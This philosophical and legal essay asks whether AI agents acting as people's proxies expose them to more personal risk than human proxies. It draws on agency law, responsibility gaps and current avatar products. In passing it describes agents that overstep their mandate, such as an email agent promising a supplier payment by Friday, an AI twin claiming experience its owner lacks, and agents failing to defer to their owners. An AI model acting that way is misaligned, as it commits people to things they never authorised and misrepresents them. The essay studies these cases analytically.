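# Can AI agents act as our proxies without exposing us to serious personal risk?

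## What does it mean to act through a proxy?

A proxy is a person or system that acts in someone else's place, and whose acts count as that person's own. For example, a voter who is abroad on polling day can ask a neighbour to cast the vote, and an adult child may make financial decisions for an elderly parent. The word has political roots. Floridi (2015), in *A Proxy Culture*, traces it to a late Middle English contraction of "procuracy", which meant legitimate action in the place of another, and mentions marriage by proxy as an example.

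Software now does some of the work of human proxies. In *Avatars as Proxies* (2023), the philosopher Paula Sweeney asked whether the loosely defined relation between people and their human proxies can extend to artificial proxies without exposing the people they represent to significant personal risk. She wrote about avatars, digital figures that represent a person online, and her main fear was that an avatar would have to act without enough information about what its owner would have done. AI agents, programs that send email or place orders for their users, raise the same question in more everyday situations. The answer depends partly on what we mean by "proxy" and "responsible", words that people often use loosely.

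### Standing for and standing in for

Sweeney builds on a definition by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information. On his definition, one thing is a proxy for another exactly when it meets two conditions: it "stands for" the other thing, and it can also "stand in for" it. To stand for something is to represent it, as a name represents its bearer, while to stand in for something is to take its place and act instead of it. Floridi calls something that meets only one of these conditions a "degenerate" proxy. He uses the word in its mathematical sense, in which a point is a degenerate sphere because its radius is zero.

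A full proxy both stands for something and stands in for it. People can deal with the proxy instead of the thing it represents, and they can still tell the two apart. A sign only stands for something. The word "cup" represents a cup, but nobody can drink from it. A surrogate, such as chicory coffee, only stands in for something, so people can drink it in place of coffee without even knowing that it replaces anything.

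Floridi was writing about a whole culture, and his essay opens with travellers who rely on TripAdvisor instead of checking a hotel in person. Sweeney applies the definition to people and concludes that a proxy's acts count as the acts of the person represented only if the proxy both stands in for that person and stands for them. Someone who keeps your place in a queue stands in for you but doesn't stand for you, so if he insults the woman behind him, the insult doesn't count as yours. A telepresence robot, which shows your face in a distant room while you steer it, stands for you but doesn't stand in for you, because you are still doing the acting.

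One weakness of the definition is that standing for someone depends partly on whether other people see it that way. Sweeney imagines a council whose members deal with a stand-in for so long that they come to treat him as a member in his own right. He then begins to stop being a proxy, even though he has faithfully represented the absent man throughout. She thinks that the characters people play in video games could become full proxies as game worlds grow more like the real one. If she is right, software could become someone's proxy without anyone having decided that it should.

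### Bill, John and the council vote

In her most useful example, Bill chooses John to vote for him at a local council meeting. John casts the vote, but he also picks a fight with another person there. The vote counts as Bill's act, and Bill is responsible for its consequences, but John is responsible for the violence.

Bill is the principal, the person on whose behalf a proxy acts. John is the proxy. The council is a third party, a term that covers anyone the proxy deals with or affects on the principal's behalf. A proxy's mandate is the set of acts that the principal has authorised, with its limits. John's mandate is only to cast one vote. Bill probably never told John not to hit anyone. Sweeney observes that such limits come more often from the context and the history of proxy voting than from explicit words. The same background also widens the mandate a little, since nobody would expect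 John to phone Bill before asking the chair when the vote takes place.

*Understanding Agency* (2019), a legal article, defines an agent as someone who has a "proxy power", meaning a power to exercise at least one of another person's own powers. This definition fits the example well. When John voted, he exercised a power that was Bill's, but Bill had no power to hit people that he could have lent to anyone. The case is harder if John votes for the wrong side. He is then using Bill's power against Bill's wishes, and whether the vote stands depends on the kind of legal authority John has.

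An AI agent also involves a provider, the company that builds, hosts or sells the software. No one in the council story plays this role.

### Carrying a decision and making one

A messenger carries a decision the principal has already made, while a proxy with discretion makes the decision for the principal. Under Germany's civil code, the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, the two have different consequences.

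Suppose a buyer sends a messenger to order ten chairs, and the messenger says a hundred. Under sections 119 to 121, the buyer can cancel the order as a mistake if he acts promptly and would not have placed it had he known the facts and judged them sensibly. Under section 122, he must then compensate a seller who relied on the order, up to what a valid order would have been worth to the seller, unless the seller knew or should have known of the error. The provision on faulty transmission covers a "facility" as well as a person, so a device can also count as a messenger.

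Now suppose that the buyer authorises a colleague to furnish the office, and she decides to order a hundred chairs. If the order is within her authority, it takes effect directly for and against the buyer under section 164. There is no transmission error, because she said what she meant. If a dispute arises over what the buying side knew or intended, her state of mind generally counts under section 166, because she made the decision. But the buyer's own knowledge counts more when he decides more, so if she followed his specific directions, he cannot rely on her ignorance of facts that he knew himself.

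Someone called a "proxy" can have either of the two roles. British voters who appoint a proxy have to tell that person which candidate they want, according to the government's guidance page *Voting by proxy*, so the proxy is close to a messenger. One person can also move between the roles. In Sweeney's medical example, a patient has told her healthcare proxy that she wants to donate her organs, and his duty is to pass this on whatever he thinks of organ donation. If the two never discussed it, he has to work out what she would have wanted from what else he knows about her. He is then making a judgement that she never made, though he must still leave his own preferences out of it.

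Software can also fall on either side of the line. A program that forwards a customer's order unchanged is a messenger, but the legal scholar Gunther Teubner argues in *Digital Personhood* (2018) that software acts autonomously in the legal sense once it stops merely reacting to stimuli, pursues its own goals and makes unpredictable decisions under uncertainty. He also proposes a limited legal status for such software, which is much more contested. The test is useful without that proposal, although unpredictability alone cannot be enough, since a faulty messenger is unpredictable too.

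### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software, usually a language model with tools, that pursues a goal and takes actions for a user. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. Tools, such as a web browser or an email account, turn that text into actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent's work as a repeating loop of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. An agent booking a flight might read the user's calendar, try to reserve a seat, find that the cheap fare has gone and search again. Its action space is everything it can reach as it works, which depends on the tools and permissions people have given it.

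Definitions of an AI agent differ in their details. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, requires a language model that keeps a record of its state between interactions, plans in several steps, uses outside tools and can act without human approval of each step. This excludes plain chatbots, which have neither tools nor a lasting state, and traditional automation that runs without AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of products in use, included systems that can do most tasks independently but still rely on the user for critical decisions. In practice, it looked for the ability to choose tools and to write to a computer. The ability to write to a computer and freedom from step-by-step approval matter most for a proxy. Software that can only read and talk has few ways to commit a person to anything.

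Developers partly decide how much an agent does alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and argues that developers can set it separately from capability. With the same model and tools, they could build an agent that asks the user before every purchase or before none. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) appeared to be at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. They sent email and managed files by themselves, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence and they should defer to their owner. Most people would hesitate to give a human proxy with that weakness broad authority.

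An AI agent is a proxy only when it represents someone to other people. An agent that sorts the photographs on its owner's laptop does a task in the owner's place but doesn't represent the owner to anyone. The same software becomes a proxy when it writes to the landlord in the owner's name.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) shall act on his behalf and under his control, and the agent agrees to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent owes the principal loyalty. Kleinberger (2011), in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, explains that both sides must consent, though the consent may be informal or implied. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software does not give such consent. *Using Agency Law to Tame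 AI Agents* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist's agent, a tool that adds to our capacity, with the legal agent, who extends the principal's legal personality. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under the common law. Here, "human agent" therefore means a person who acts for a principal in the legal sense, and "AI agent" means the software.

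A contribution to the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) separates the inward-looking consequences of agency, which are the duties that principal and agent owe each other, from the outward-looking ones, which come from dealings with third parties. An AI agent can produce outward effects, for example by placing an order that a seller accepts. But it cannot owe its principal a duty of loyalty, so no one owes that duty unless the law places it on the provider.

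Consent is a problem for Sweeney's account too. She describes the proxy relation as a pre-legal arrangement established by mutual consent and maintained by community recognition, yet she treats an advanced avatar, which cannot consent, as a clear case of a full proxy. Floridi's definition does not mention consent. The simplest fix is to require consent only from the principal and otherwise rely on recognition by third parties.

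### Four ways of being responsible

Suppose that John's vote tips the council into closing a library. Is Bill responsible? That depends on which of four things the question means.

Bill may be blameworthy, meaning that he deserves criticism for some fault of his own. He probably does if he sent John knowing that John never listens to instructions. Or Bill may have to answer for the vote. Since the vote was his, the library's users can fairly ask him to explain it, and "John cast it" is a weak reply. If Bill has excellent reasons for closing the library, he still has to answer for the vote but deserves no blame for it.

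Legal liability is exposure to a court's order, most often an order to pay, and it does not require blame. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as carelessly injuring someone) that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer chose and supervised them well. Being liable is also different from bearing the cost. An insurer may pay what a court orders the employer to pay, and a traveller whose proxy books a non-refundable room for the wrong week loses the money even though she has wronged nobody and no court is involved.

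Sweeney conflates several of these. She writes that the represented person will bear the consequences of mishaps and the responsibility for harm to others, and cites the rule on employers as support. That rule is good evidence that the law sometimes makes one person pay for another's act, but it doesn't show that the person who pays deserves blame.

### Personal risk and the human benchmark

Personal risk is the principal's exposure to legal liability, financial loss, moral blame or damage to reputation through a proxy's acts. Reputation is included because it can suffer even when the principal is not responsible for the act. John's fight was not Bill's act, but the neighbours may still think less of Bill for having picked him, and Sweeney concedes that the choice of a proxy can taint the person who made it. Harm to third parties counts as personal risk only to the extent that it also affects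 the principal in one of these ways, so a rule that spared principals every loss could eliminate their risk while leaving others to bear the losses.

Sweeney asked about "significant" risk, which needs a measure because no proxy is free of risk. The *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch* has provisions for people who conclude contracts in another's name without authority, which suggests that this failure is ordinary. A sensible standard is that an AI proxy is safe if using it exposes the principal to roughly the same personal risk as using a competent human proxy for the same task. Competent here means reliable but not exceptional. Few people would hire anyone for a small errand, so in those cases the human proxy is more a benchmark than a real alternative.

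A human proxy and an AI agent with the same error rate can expose the principal to different risks. Under section 179 of the German Civil Code, a human agent who cannot prove his authority may have to perform the contract himself or compensate the other party if the principal refuses to approve it. An AI agent has no money to do either. The risk also depends on how often the proxy acts. If both make a mistake in one of every hundred matters, the principal can expect about one mistake every ten months from a human who handles ten matters a month, and about ten every month from an AI agent that handles a thousand.

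## Why might an AI proxy put its principal at more risk than a human one?

Human proxies make mistakes too, so the fact that an AI proxy can get things wrong doesn't show that it is riskier. Sweeney offers a reason to think that it is. A proxy often has to act without knowing what the principal would have done, and she doubts that software can handle this as well as a person can. Her argument is about avatars, but it works for any artificial proxy:

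1. A principal is responsible for what her full proxy does.
2. Every proxy sometimes has to act without knowing what the principal would have done.
3. People deal with such situations by using common sense, which an artificial proxy may not be able to reproduce.
4. Therefore, someone with an artificial proxy may run a high risk of being responsible for acts that she would not have done herself.

Sweeney calls a situation in which the proxy lacks this knowledge an "epistemic gap". The problem it causes is nearly the reverse of the "responsibility gap" that philosophers who write about AI often worry about, in which a machine does harm and nobody is a fair candidate to answer for it. If an automated system unfairly rejects a loan application, for example, we can argue about whether to blame the designer, the people who chose the data or the bank. A proxy arrangement seems to settle the argument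 by making the principal responsible. Sweeney fears that the principal will be held responsible even when she had no part in the decision.

She advises that if the human arrangement can't be transferred safely, we should be wary of letting avatars represent us more and more. She doesn't claim to have shown that artificial proxies can never be safe.

### How simple instructions run out

Even exact instructions can leave a proxy with decisions to make. Suppose you tell your proxy whom to vote for in a local election, and then your candidate withdraws. Should the proxy abstain or pick someone else? Or suppose the candidate stays in the race, but newspapers expose her as a fraud just before the vote. Should the proxy still vote for her?

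Sweeney's two examples are difficult in different ways. If the candidate withdraws, the proxy can't carry out the instruction, which is a sign that something is wrong. If the candidate is exposed as a fraud, the proxy can still carry it out. A human proxy who had read the news would probably hesitate, but a program that only checked whether the name was still on the ballot would vote for the fraud. A proxy therefore needs common sense to recognize when its instructions don't cover a situation, as well as to decide what to do about it.

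Her medical example shows what filling a gap involves. A proxy knows that the patient wanted to donate her organs, and the hospital now asks whether it may give her body to medical science. Her willingness to donate organs suggests she would have agreed, but she also wanted a traditional funeral, which suggests she wouldn't. The proxy could ask her friends and relatives, but then he has to decide whether a cousin who saw her last month is a better guide than an old friend who knew her well twenty years ago.

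No rule settles this, and Sweeney doesn't think better preparation would have avoided it. A proxy is supposed to decide as closely as possible to the way another person would. People's decisions depend on many small details of the situation, so a proxy will keep meeting cases that nobody discussed.

### Could the proxy avoid the gaps?

Sweeney is right that a proxy's instructions can't be complete. She argues that real situations vary too finely for anyone to foresee them all, and that a useful proxy has to respond to what nobody foresaw. But incomplete instructions can still help. For example, "If my candidate drops out, abstain" removes one of her two voting problems. The test is whether the remaining risk is greater than with a competent human proxy, who also works from incomplete instructions.

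The proxy could instead do nothing whenever it is unsure. Sweeney objects that epistemic gaps are so common that such a proxy would rarely be useful, and that doing nothing can also cause harm for which the principal is liable. For example, if Bill's vote would have saved the library, a proxy that abstains has helped to close it.

The seriousness of these objections depends on the task. When a proxy fails to make an everyday purchase, its principal can often fix the mistake the next day. If it hesitates over a concert ticket, she misses an evening out. But if it hesitates over renewing her house insurance, she could lose her house in a fire and have no insurance to replace it.

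Sweeney also leaves out a third option, asking the principal. She points out that people often use a proxy because they are unavailable, and an unconscious patient can't answer questions. But an executive in another meeting can usually answer a text message, which software can send within seconds. Still, she might as well do the job herself if the proxy asks about every gap, and it can't ask about gaps it doesn't notice. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had the second problem, since they could not reliably recognise when to defer to their owners.

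### Is software worse at common sense?

The first two steps of the argument apply to John as much as to an avatar. Bill has to answer for John's vote, and John may not know what Bill would have wanted. These steps give us a reason to be careful with any proxy. Only the claim about common sense supports the conclusion that an artificial proxy is riskier.

That claim is empirical, and Sweeney made it cautiously in 2023, writing that the human approach "may be difficult to replicate with an artificial system". Her evidence is the record of automated decision systems, including COMPAS, a program that has informed criminal sentencing, and the algorithmic tools that some American states have used to evaluate teachers. Both led to court cases.

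These examples are good evidence that automated judgements can be unreliable and unfair, but they are weak evidence about proxies. COMPAS scores strangers for a court, whereas a proxy has to work out what one particular person would choose, using what it knows about her. A system could be bad at one task and good at the other, so we can learn how well current AI agents predict a person's choices only from experiments that test them on that.

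A neighbour who casts your vote may know very little about your politics. The avatar Sweeney imagines would keep a growing record of its owner's conversations, preferences and decisions, and use it to build a predictive model of her behaviour. That record could easily contain more about her than a neighbour knows. But the neighbour knows what people in general are like, so he can guess that you wouldn't want to elect a fraud even if you have never discussed politics with him. This general knowledge seems to be most of what Sweeney means by common sense, and more data about one person doesn't automatically supply it.

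The risk to the principal depends on how much a proxy's wrong guesses cost as well as how many it makes. Suppose that a human proxy and an AI agent each meet twenty gaps in a year. The human guesses wrong four times, and each mistake costs the principal £10, so she loses £40. The agent guesses wrong only twice, but it makes stranger mistakes that cost £500 each, so she loses £1,000. The agent would be the riskier proxy even though it guesses wrong less often. Showing that software is safe in this respect would therefore require measuring both the frequency and the severity of its mistakes.

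### Is filling a gap part of the mandate?

Sweeney's own example of John's fight shows that her first premise also needs a qualification. A principal is responsible only for what the proxy does within the mandate, and when a proxy fills a gap, it may be unclear whether the proxy is still acting within that mandate.

Suppose Bill tells John to vote for Khan as chair of the council, but Khan withdraws and John votes for Reed. If Bill authorised John only to vote for Khan, the vote for Reed is not Bill's act. If Bill authorised John to use his vote and named Khan as his preference, the vote for Reed is Bill's act and he has to answer for it. Bill's words may fit both readings.

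What Bill would have wanted may differ from what he authorised. He might have been delighted with Reed without ever having given John permission to choose, or he might have told John to use his judgement and then been appalled by the result. Sweeney's conclusion requires a case like the second, where the proxy acts within the mandate but not as the principal would have acted. Such cases exist, but they are less common than cases where a proxy guesses wrong.

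This reduces the risk that Sweeney describes, but it creates another, because somebody has to decide where the mandate ended. That usually happens after something has gone wrong, when Bill has reason to say that John went too far and everyone who relied on the vote has reason to say that he didn't. Broad permissions such as "deal with my email", which are natural to give an AI agent, make the dispute harder to settle. Philosophers replying to Sweeney have also asked when a proxy's act counts morally as the principal's own, a question that arises even for acts clearly inside the mandate.

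Sweeney argues that even if an avatar is more like an employee than a proxy, this wouldn't help the person it represents, because employers are liable for their employees too, under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*.

The employment doctrine is a weak fallback. A neighbour who votes for you is not your employee, so the doctrine doesn't explain why you would answer for his vote. We would also have to ask where the scope of employment ends, just as we asked where the mandate ends. And the doctrine mainly compensates people whom an employee has wronged, so it has little bearing on a vote that the principal regrets or a tactless remark to a client. At most, it is one model for how the law might treat harm by software, and whether courts should extend it to something that nobody employs is a further question.

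### Reputation and the choice of a proxy

Sweeney claims that the choice of a proxy can taint the principal. Her example is the video game *Custer's Revenge*, in which the player's character rapes a Native American woman. The player watches the scene without controlling it, yet playing the game seems to reflect badly on him. Watching a rape scene in a film doesn't seem to reflect on the viewer in the same way, although he is just as passive. Sweeney attributes the difference to the player having chosen this character to represent him.

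Another possible explanation is that a film may show a rape in order to condemn it, while someone who plays this game has chosen entertainment that offers rape as part of the fun. The example is also less relevant to AI agents, because people mostly choose software for its price or because it came with their phone, which reveals little about their character. Carelessness, however, would reflect on them. For example, people can fairly think less of an owner who lets an agent keep writing to clients after it has insulted one.

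Smaller mistakes may matter too. Sweeney observes that it can feel like a personal insult when a website recommends music or books we would never like. She asks us to imagine an avatar making such mistakes in public while representing us. They could affect what other people think of us and perhaps, eventually, how we see ourselves.

### Employees as scapegoats

Sweeney's most sinister worry is that a company might encourage its staff to use avatars so that there is an employee to blame when an AI system causes harm.

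The worry builds on an argument in the philosopher John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). After a robot injures someone, there may be nobody who has to pay compensation, for example because the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen what the robot would do. Danaher thinks the law can solve this fairly easily, by making people liable without proof of fault or by paying victims from a social insurance fund. There may also be nobody who deserves punishment. Danaher calls this a retribution gap and thinks it is much harder to close.

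Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer. He cites evidence that all human societies punish wrongdoers, that people in experiments will punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they tend to fit the punishment to how blameworthy the offender is. As robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish. But robots lack the moral capacities that would make them deserve punishment, and the people who made them often won't deserve it either. Danaher thinks a person must have intended the harm, or been reckless or grossly negligent about it, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

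An employee with an avatar would give the angry public an identifiable person to blame. By Danaher's standard, however, she would usually be the wrong person. He accepts that someone can deserve blame for another agent's choices if she has enough control or influence over them. An employee who was in a different meeting, and whose avatar ran on software that her employer chose and configured, had very little. This is also a problem for Sweeney's argument, because she uses Danaher's point that we tend to look for someone to hold accountable as a reason to expect that principals will be held responsible. That tendency is a good reason to expect that people will blame principals, but it doesn't show that the blame would be fair.

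Not everyone accepts that a retribution gap needs to be filled. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) tries to undermine the intuitions behind the idea by explaining where they come from. Danaher himself later suggested that gaps in responsibility might sometimes be good, according to a review in the online law journal Jotwell. If so, it may be better for a company to admit that nobody deserves punishment than to punish an employee. But a manager who wants someone to blame could still blame the employee.

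Sweeney gives no example of a company that has done this, but some employers now have the means. ECNS's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (2026) describes a gaming media company in Shandong, in eastern China, where staff dealt with an AI model trained on the working habits and conversations of a colleague who had resigned. He had agreed to it. The model introduced itself as his digital avatar, answered routine questions, prepared presentations and sent calendar invitations. A free tool released in March 2026 lets anyone build something similar from a colleague's chat logs and weekly reports, and industry insiders told ECNS that some companies require current employees to hand over their skills in this form.

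This shows how things can be done in a person's name without their control, though none of it is evidence of scapegoating. Suppose the Shandong model, which represents the former employee, sends a client the wrong figures. The employee can't correct the model. It acts on the company's behalf, so the company is the principal and should answer for the mistake, even if the client remembers only the employee's name.

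### From the imagined executive to real products

In 2023, Sweeney imagined an overstretched executive sending avatars to several meetings at once, a doctor leaving one to deliver bad news, and an employee who is good at everything except public speaking letting one give the presentation. She thought an avatar good enough to be a full proxy was "perhaps still some way off". Companies now sell many products that resemble these examples, but most of the ones with a human face don't decide anything.

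Zoom (2026) announced lifelike avatars for its video meetings on 10 March 2026 and expected to release them that month. By July, Zoom was describing them as available. The user uploads a photo and passes a check that she is a real person, and the avatar copies her expressions and head movements during the meeting. Her camera has to be on, and the other participants see a small watermark identifying the avatar. She is present throughout and does all the talking, so the avatar, like Sweeney's telepresence robot, represents her without acting in her place.

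Zoom also offers avatars for recorded clips, which suit employees who hate giving presentations. The user provides a script, and an avatar with her face and voice reads it out. The avatar is a messenger, and it doesn't have to fill any gaps because it never has to respond to anyone. But AI can help write the script, and if the user doesn't check it, her avatar may say things she never decided to say. Zhang, Villa and El Ali (2026), in *Is it Me?*, observe that advances in generative AI, speech synthesis and avatars now make possible systems that act as proxies for their users as well as helping them communicate.

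The closest match to the executive came from HeyGen, a company that makes AI video avatars. HeyGen advertised an Interactive Avatar that could attend several Zoom meetings at once and would "think, talk, and make decisions just like you". According to the trade publication UC Today, users could look through their calendar and assign an avatar to the meetings they wanted to miss. Four months earlier, according to No Jitter, another trade publication, Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, had talked about "digital twins" attending meetings for people.

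HeyGen's own description of its product gives reasons to doubt its advertised promise about decisions. In Zoom's app store, HeyGen said it could create a personal avatar that "thinks and talks like you" from a two-minute recording. Customers could add instructions and background knowledge, and a language model from OpenAI produced the conversation. Two minutes of video may be enough to copy a face and a voice, but it reveals almost nothing about whether someone would accept a later delivery date or a smaller budget. When the instructions didn't cover a decision, the avatar would have had to rely on whatever plausible answer the language model produced. An avatar that looked and sounded like the customer would therefore still have had Sweeney's epistemic gap.

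HeyGen's notice *Streaming API Deprecated* gave 31 March 2026 as the closing date for Interactive Avatar. HeyGen describes the product's successor, LiveAvatar, as a platform on which developers can build avatars that converse in real time. Developers could presumably use it to build another stand-in for meetings, but HeyGen presents it mainly as a way to add talking avatars to other companies' services.

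Some executives have AI doubles. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, trained an AI agent on his interviews, writing and internal messages to help him draft texts. He was impressed enough to let his more than 1,000 employees talk to it, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that companies were building clones of chief executives for earnings calls and internal communication, and that Meta was working on one of Mark Zuckerberg.

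A double that only talks can still cause harm, because it has to decide what to say and a chief executive's words can have consequences. If an employee asks Allaire's double whether her project is safe and it says yes, she may turn down another job. Allaire would then have to honour an assurance he never gave or tell her his double was wrong. A job applicant could have a similar problem. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin to the first interview* (Stoller, 2026) raises the prospect of AI twins in recruitment. A twin that claimed experience its owner doesn't have could lose her the job and make her look like a liar.

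Other software does some of an absent person's work without imitating her. Zoom's AI Companion can join a meeting on a user's behalf to transcribe it, summarise it and deliver follow-ups. That is much less risky than negotiating for her, although an inaccurate summary can still mislead her. Lacsina (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches AI that starts working before your meeting ends* that Anthropic's Claude can now join a work meeting and prepare documents during the call. The people in the meeting can check those documents before anyone relies on them.

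Products without an avatar may raise Sweeney's problem most directly. On the day Zoom announced its lifelike avatars, it also announced personal agents and workflows that "act on a user's behalf" (*Work smarter, create faster*, 2026). If such an agent replies to a supplier or agrees to a deadline, it has to work out what its user would have wanted, and there may be no watermark to show the supplier that the user hasn't seen the message.

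## When does a proxy's act count morally as the principal's own?

Suppose an AI agent that handles Amira's business email promises a supplier that she will pay by Friday. Amira had told it to keep her suppliers happy, but she had never thought about a payment date. If she doesn't pay by then, has she broken a promise? Whether the law binds her is a separate question, but morally the answer depends on whether the agent's promise counts as hers.

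Philosophers have several accounts of how one person's act can count as another's. They developed these accounts for people and organisations, so each one requires a proxy to have something that software may lack.

### Authority given in advance

Thomas Hobbes set out a classic account in chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), using terms from the theatre. The "author" owns what the "actor" says and does because he gave the actor authority to say and do it. An agreement the actor makes binds the author as if the author had made it himself, but only if the actor had authority to make it. Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing what authority he has does so at his own risk.

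On this account, almost everything that matters happens before the proxy acts. There must be an author who can give authority. Hobbes thought that an overseer could represent a bridge, for example, but that someone other than the bridge had to authorise him. He required much less of the actor. His actors are people, but they don't have to care about the author or share his reasons, so an AI agent could apparently serve as an actor. The promise to the supplier would be Amira's as long as "keep my suppliers happy" gave the agent authority to name a date.

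The political theorist Hanna Pitkin criticised this view in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She thought it too formal, because it covers how representation begins and ends but not how a representative should behave in between. On this view, a ruler with unlimited authority would represent his subjects just as well by ruining them as by serving them. She also noticed that the arrangement is lopsided, since the representative gains rights while the people he represents gain responsibilities. She argued that representing people means acting in their interests and being responsive to them.

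Amira is in the position that worried Pitkin. If she clicks "allow" when the software asks for access to her email, Hobbes's account could make her the author of whatever it writes afterwards. Pitkin's standard is better for judging whether the agent represents her well. The agent can partly meet that standard by asking what she wants and adjusting when she corrects it. But an agent that represents her badly still represents her. When a lazy lawyer concedes a point he should have fought, his client has still conceded it. So Pitkin's criticism gives Amira grounds to complain about her agent, but it doesn't show that the promise wasn't hers.

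### A role that other people recognise

A company can announce a new policy through a spokesperson. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues in *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014) that her words count as the company's announcement because the company gave her that role and her audience recognises it. The same explanation works for two individuals. John's raised hand counts as Bill's vote because the council accepts that John is there to vote on Bill's behalf.

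Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, builds on Ludwig's work and treats an act by proxy as a single act made up of the principal's authorisation and the proxy's execution. Bill was at home during the vote, but he did his part of the voting when he appointed John. A principal can only pass on a power that she has, so you can't authorise an estate agent to sell a house you don't own. Nobody can authorise a murder either. Someone who orders one is seriously guilty, but Garcia-Godinez thinks we are speaking loosely if we say that she killed by proxy.

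He also points out that an act can belong to the principal under one description and not under another. Suppose a company tells its spokesperson to announce a policy but leaves the wording to her, and she uses derogatory language. The company announced the policy, but it may not be the author of the insult. This matters for AI agents because users tend to give general instructions and leave the details to the software. Amira, for example, may count as having replied to the supplier but not as having promised to pay by Friday.

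That wouldn't free her of all responsibility. Garcia-Godinez distinguishes the author of an act from someone who merely owns its consequences. A dog's owner may have to pay for damage the dog does, although she didn't do it herself and can't authorise a dog to do anything. The company may likewise have some responsibility for the insult.

On Garcia-Godinez's account, an AI agent looks more like the dog than the spokesperson. He holds that a proxy must be an autonomous agent who accepts the role. We can decide that a piece of paper counts as a dollar, but we can't make someone a proxy without their agreement. Software can be autonomous in the engineer's sense, but it can't take on an obligation by agreeing to it. If he is right, the promise to the supplier can't be Amira's own act, though she may have to bear its consequences.

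This condition is probably too strict. Accepting the role explains why John has duties to Bill and why we can blame him for neglecting them, but it doesn't explain as clearly why the vote is Bill's. Suppose John agreed as a joke, without meaning to take on any duty, and then voted exactly as Bill had asked. The vote would still be Bill's. So the simplest fix for Sweeney's account, requiring consent only from the principal, seems to work here too.

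### Using someone else's standing

In *Acting on Behalf of Another*, Edlich and Vandieken distinguish three things we often confuse: acting for someone's sake, in her interest and on her behalf. If a colleague picks up Sally's pencil out of kindness, he acts for her sake. If he does it because he is about to ask her for a favour, he acts in her interest but for his own sake. He doesn't act on her behalf in either case, because he isn't using any claim, duty or power of hers. Someone who casts an absent friend's vote does act on her behalf, because his power to cast it derives from hers.

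They distinguish two ways of acting on someone's behalf. A bystander who speaks up for the victim of a crime supports her, but she can still speak for herself. A representative takes the principal's place. Once a voter has transferred her vote to a proxy, she can't also cast it herself. A client whose lawyer is negotiating for her must withdraw his authority before she can take over.

Software does better on this account than we might expect. A proxy's motives don't matter, so an AI agent isn't disqualified by not caring about its user. It can also exercise a power, in that its message can change what the supplier is entitled to expect. Taking on a duty is harder. Edlich and Vandieken say that a spokesperson takes over the duty to answer questions. If she ignores the journalists, she has failed to do something she ought to have done. When a company uses an AI agent instead, the duty stays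 with the company, so the company has failed if the agent ignores them.

An AI agent also rarely replaces its user completely. Edlich and Vandieken allow that replacement comes in degrees. Amira, for example, can still write to the supplier herself at any time, which makes mistakes easier to correct but makes it harder for her to say that the matter was outside her control.

*Vicarious Actions and Social Teleology* proposes a test that depends more on what the principal expected. Someone acts vicariously when she responds to the demand of another person who knew that the demand was likely to succeed. If software can respond to a demand in the relevant sense, the test fits the ordinary case well. Amira asks for a reply to the supplier and expects to get one, and her purpose explains why the agent wrote it. The test fits the promise less well, because she did not ask for or expect one.

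### The missing second person

Software can therefore meet many of the conditions for making an act the principal's, but it can't be a second responsible person. Suppose Bill has taken a bribe to help close the library, and John finds out on his way to the meeting. John can refuse to cast the vote. If he casts it anyway, the library's users can blame him as well as Bill, and he can later admit what he did and try to put it right. Garcia-Godinez gives a similar example in which a seller and an estate agent both know a house has a defect. Both deserve blame if they hide it, because each had a reason to disclose it.

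Providers train language models to decline some requests, which partly substitutes for John's refusal. But an AI agent that goes along with a bribe doesn't deserve blame for it. Although it can write an apology, it has nothing of its own to make amends with.

When software takes John's place, his share of the blame may not pass to anyone else. Compensation is different, because a loss of £1,000 has to fall on someone, and if one person can't pay, the others must pay more. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another’s free intentional action*, argues that someone can be fully, though not necessarily solely, blameworthy for what another person freely does, if she intentionally created the conditions that caused it. If two people can each be fully to blame for the same act, removing one of them needn't increase the blame that the other deserves. So the corrupt Bill is just as guilty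 if he sends an AI agent instead of John, and an innocent Bill doesn't become guilty by doing so.

The provider may deserve blame too, but for its own decisions. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* discusses the "Moral Proxy Problem", which is whether an artificial agent is a moral proxy for its user or for those who can control the behavior of many such agents at once, such as designers. Suppose a provider tunes its email agent to promise quick payment because suppliers respond warmly to it. Thousands of users would then make promises they can't keep. The provider would be much better placed to notice the pattern than any one user, who would see only her own case.

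### Is the principal responsible, or is nobody?

If neither the principal nor the provider did anything wrong, there may be nobody to blame, which is the responsibility gap. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers and operators of machines that learn can't always predict or control what the machines do, and that it would be unfair to hold them responsible when they can't.

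Sweeney thinks that a proxy relation closes this gap by identifying the principal as the responsible person. But Mihaela Constantinescu, a philosopher at the University of Bucharest, thinks that avatars create another, which she calls a "proxy gap". She relies on the traditional view that you are morally responsible for an act only if you controlled it and knew enough about it. According to OwnYourAI's *GenAI Avatars*, a consultancy's summary of her argument, avatars that run on generative AI undermine both conditions. The software chooses words and gestures by itself, so the user lacks control. It also takes in new information and responds in real time, so the user may know too little to intervene and, in an emergency, might only be able to watch.

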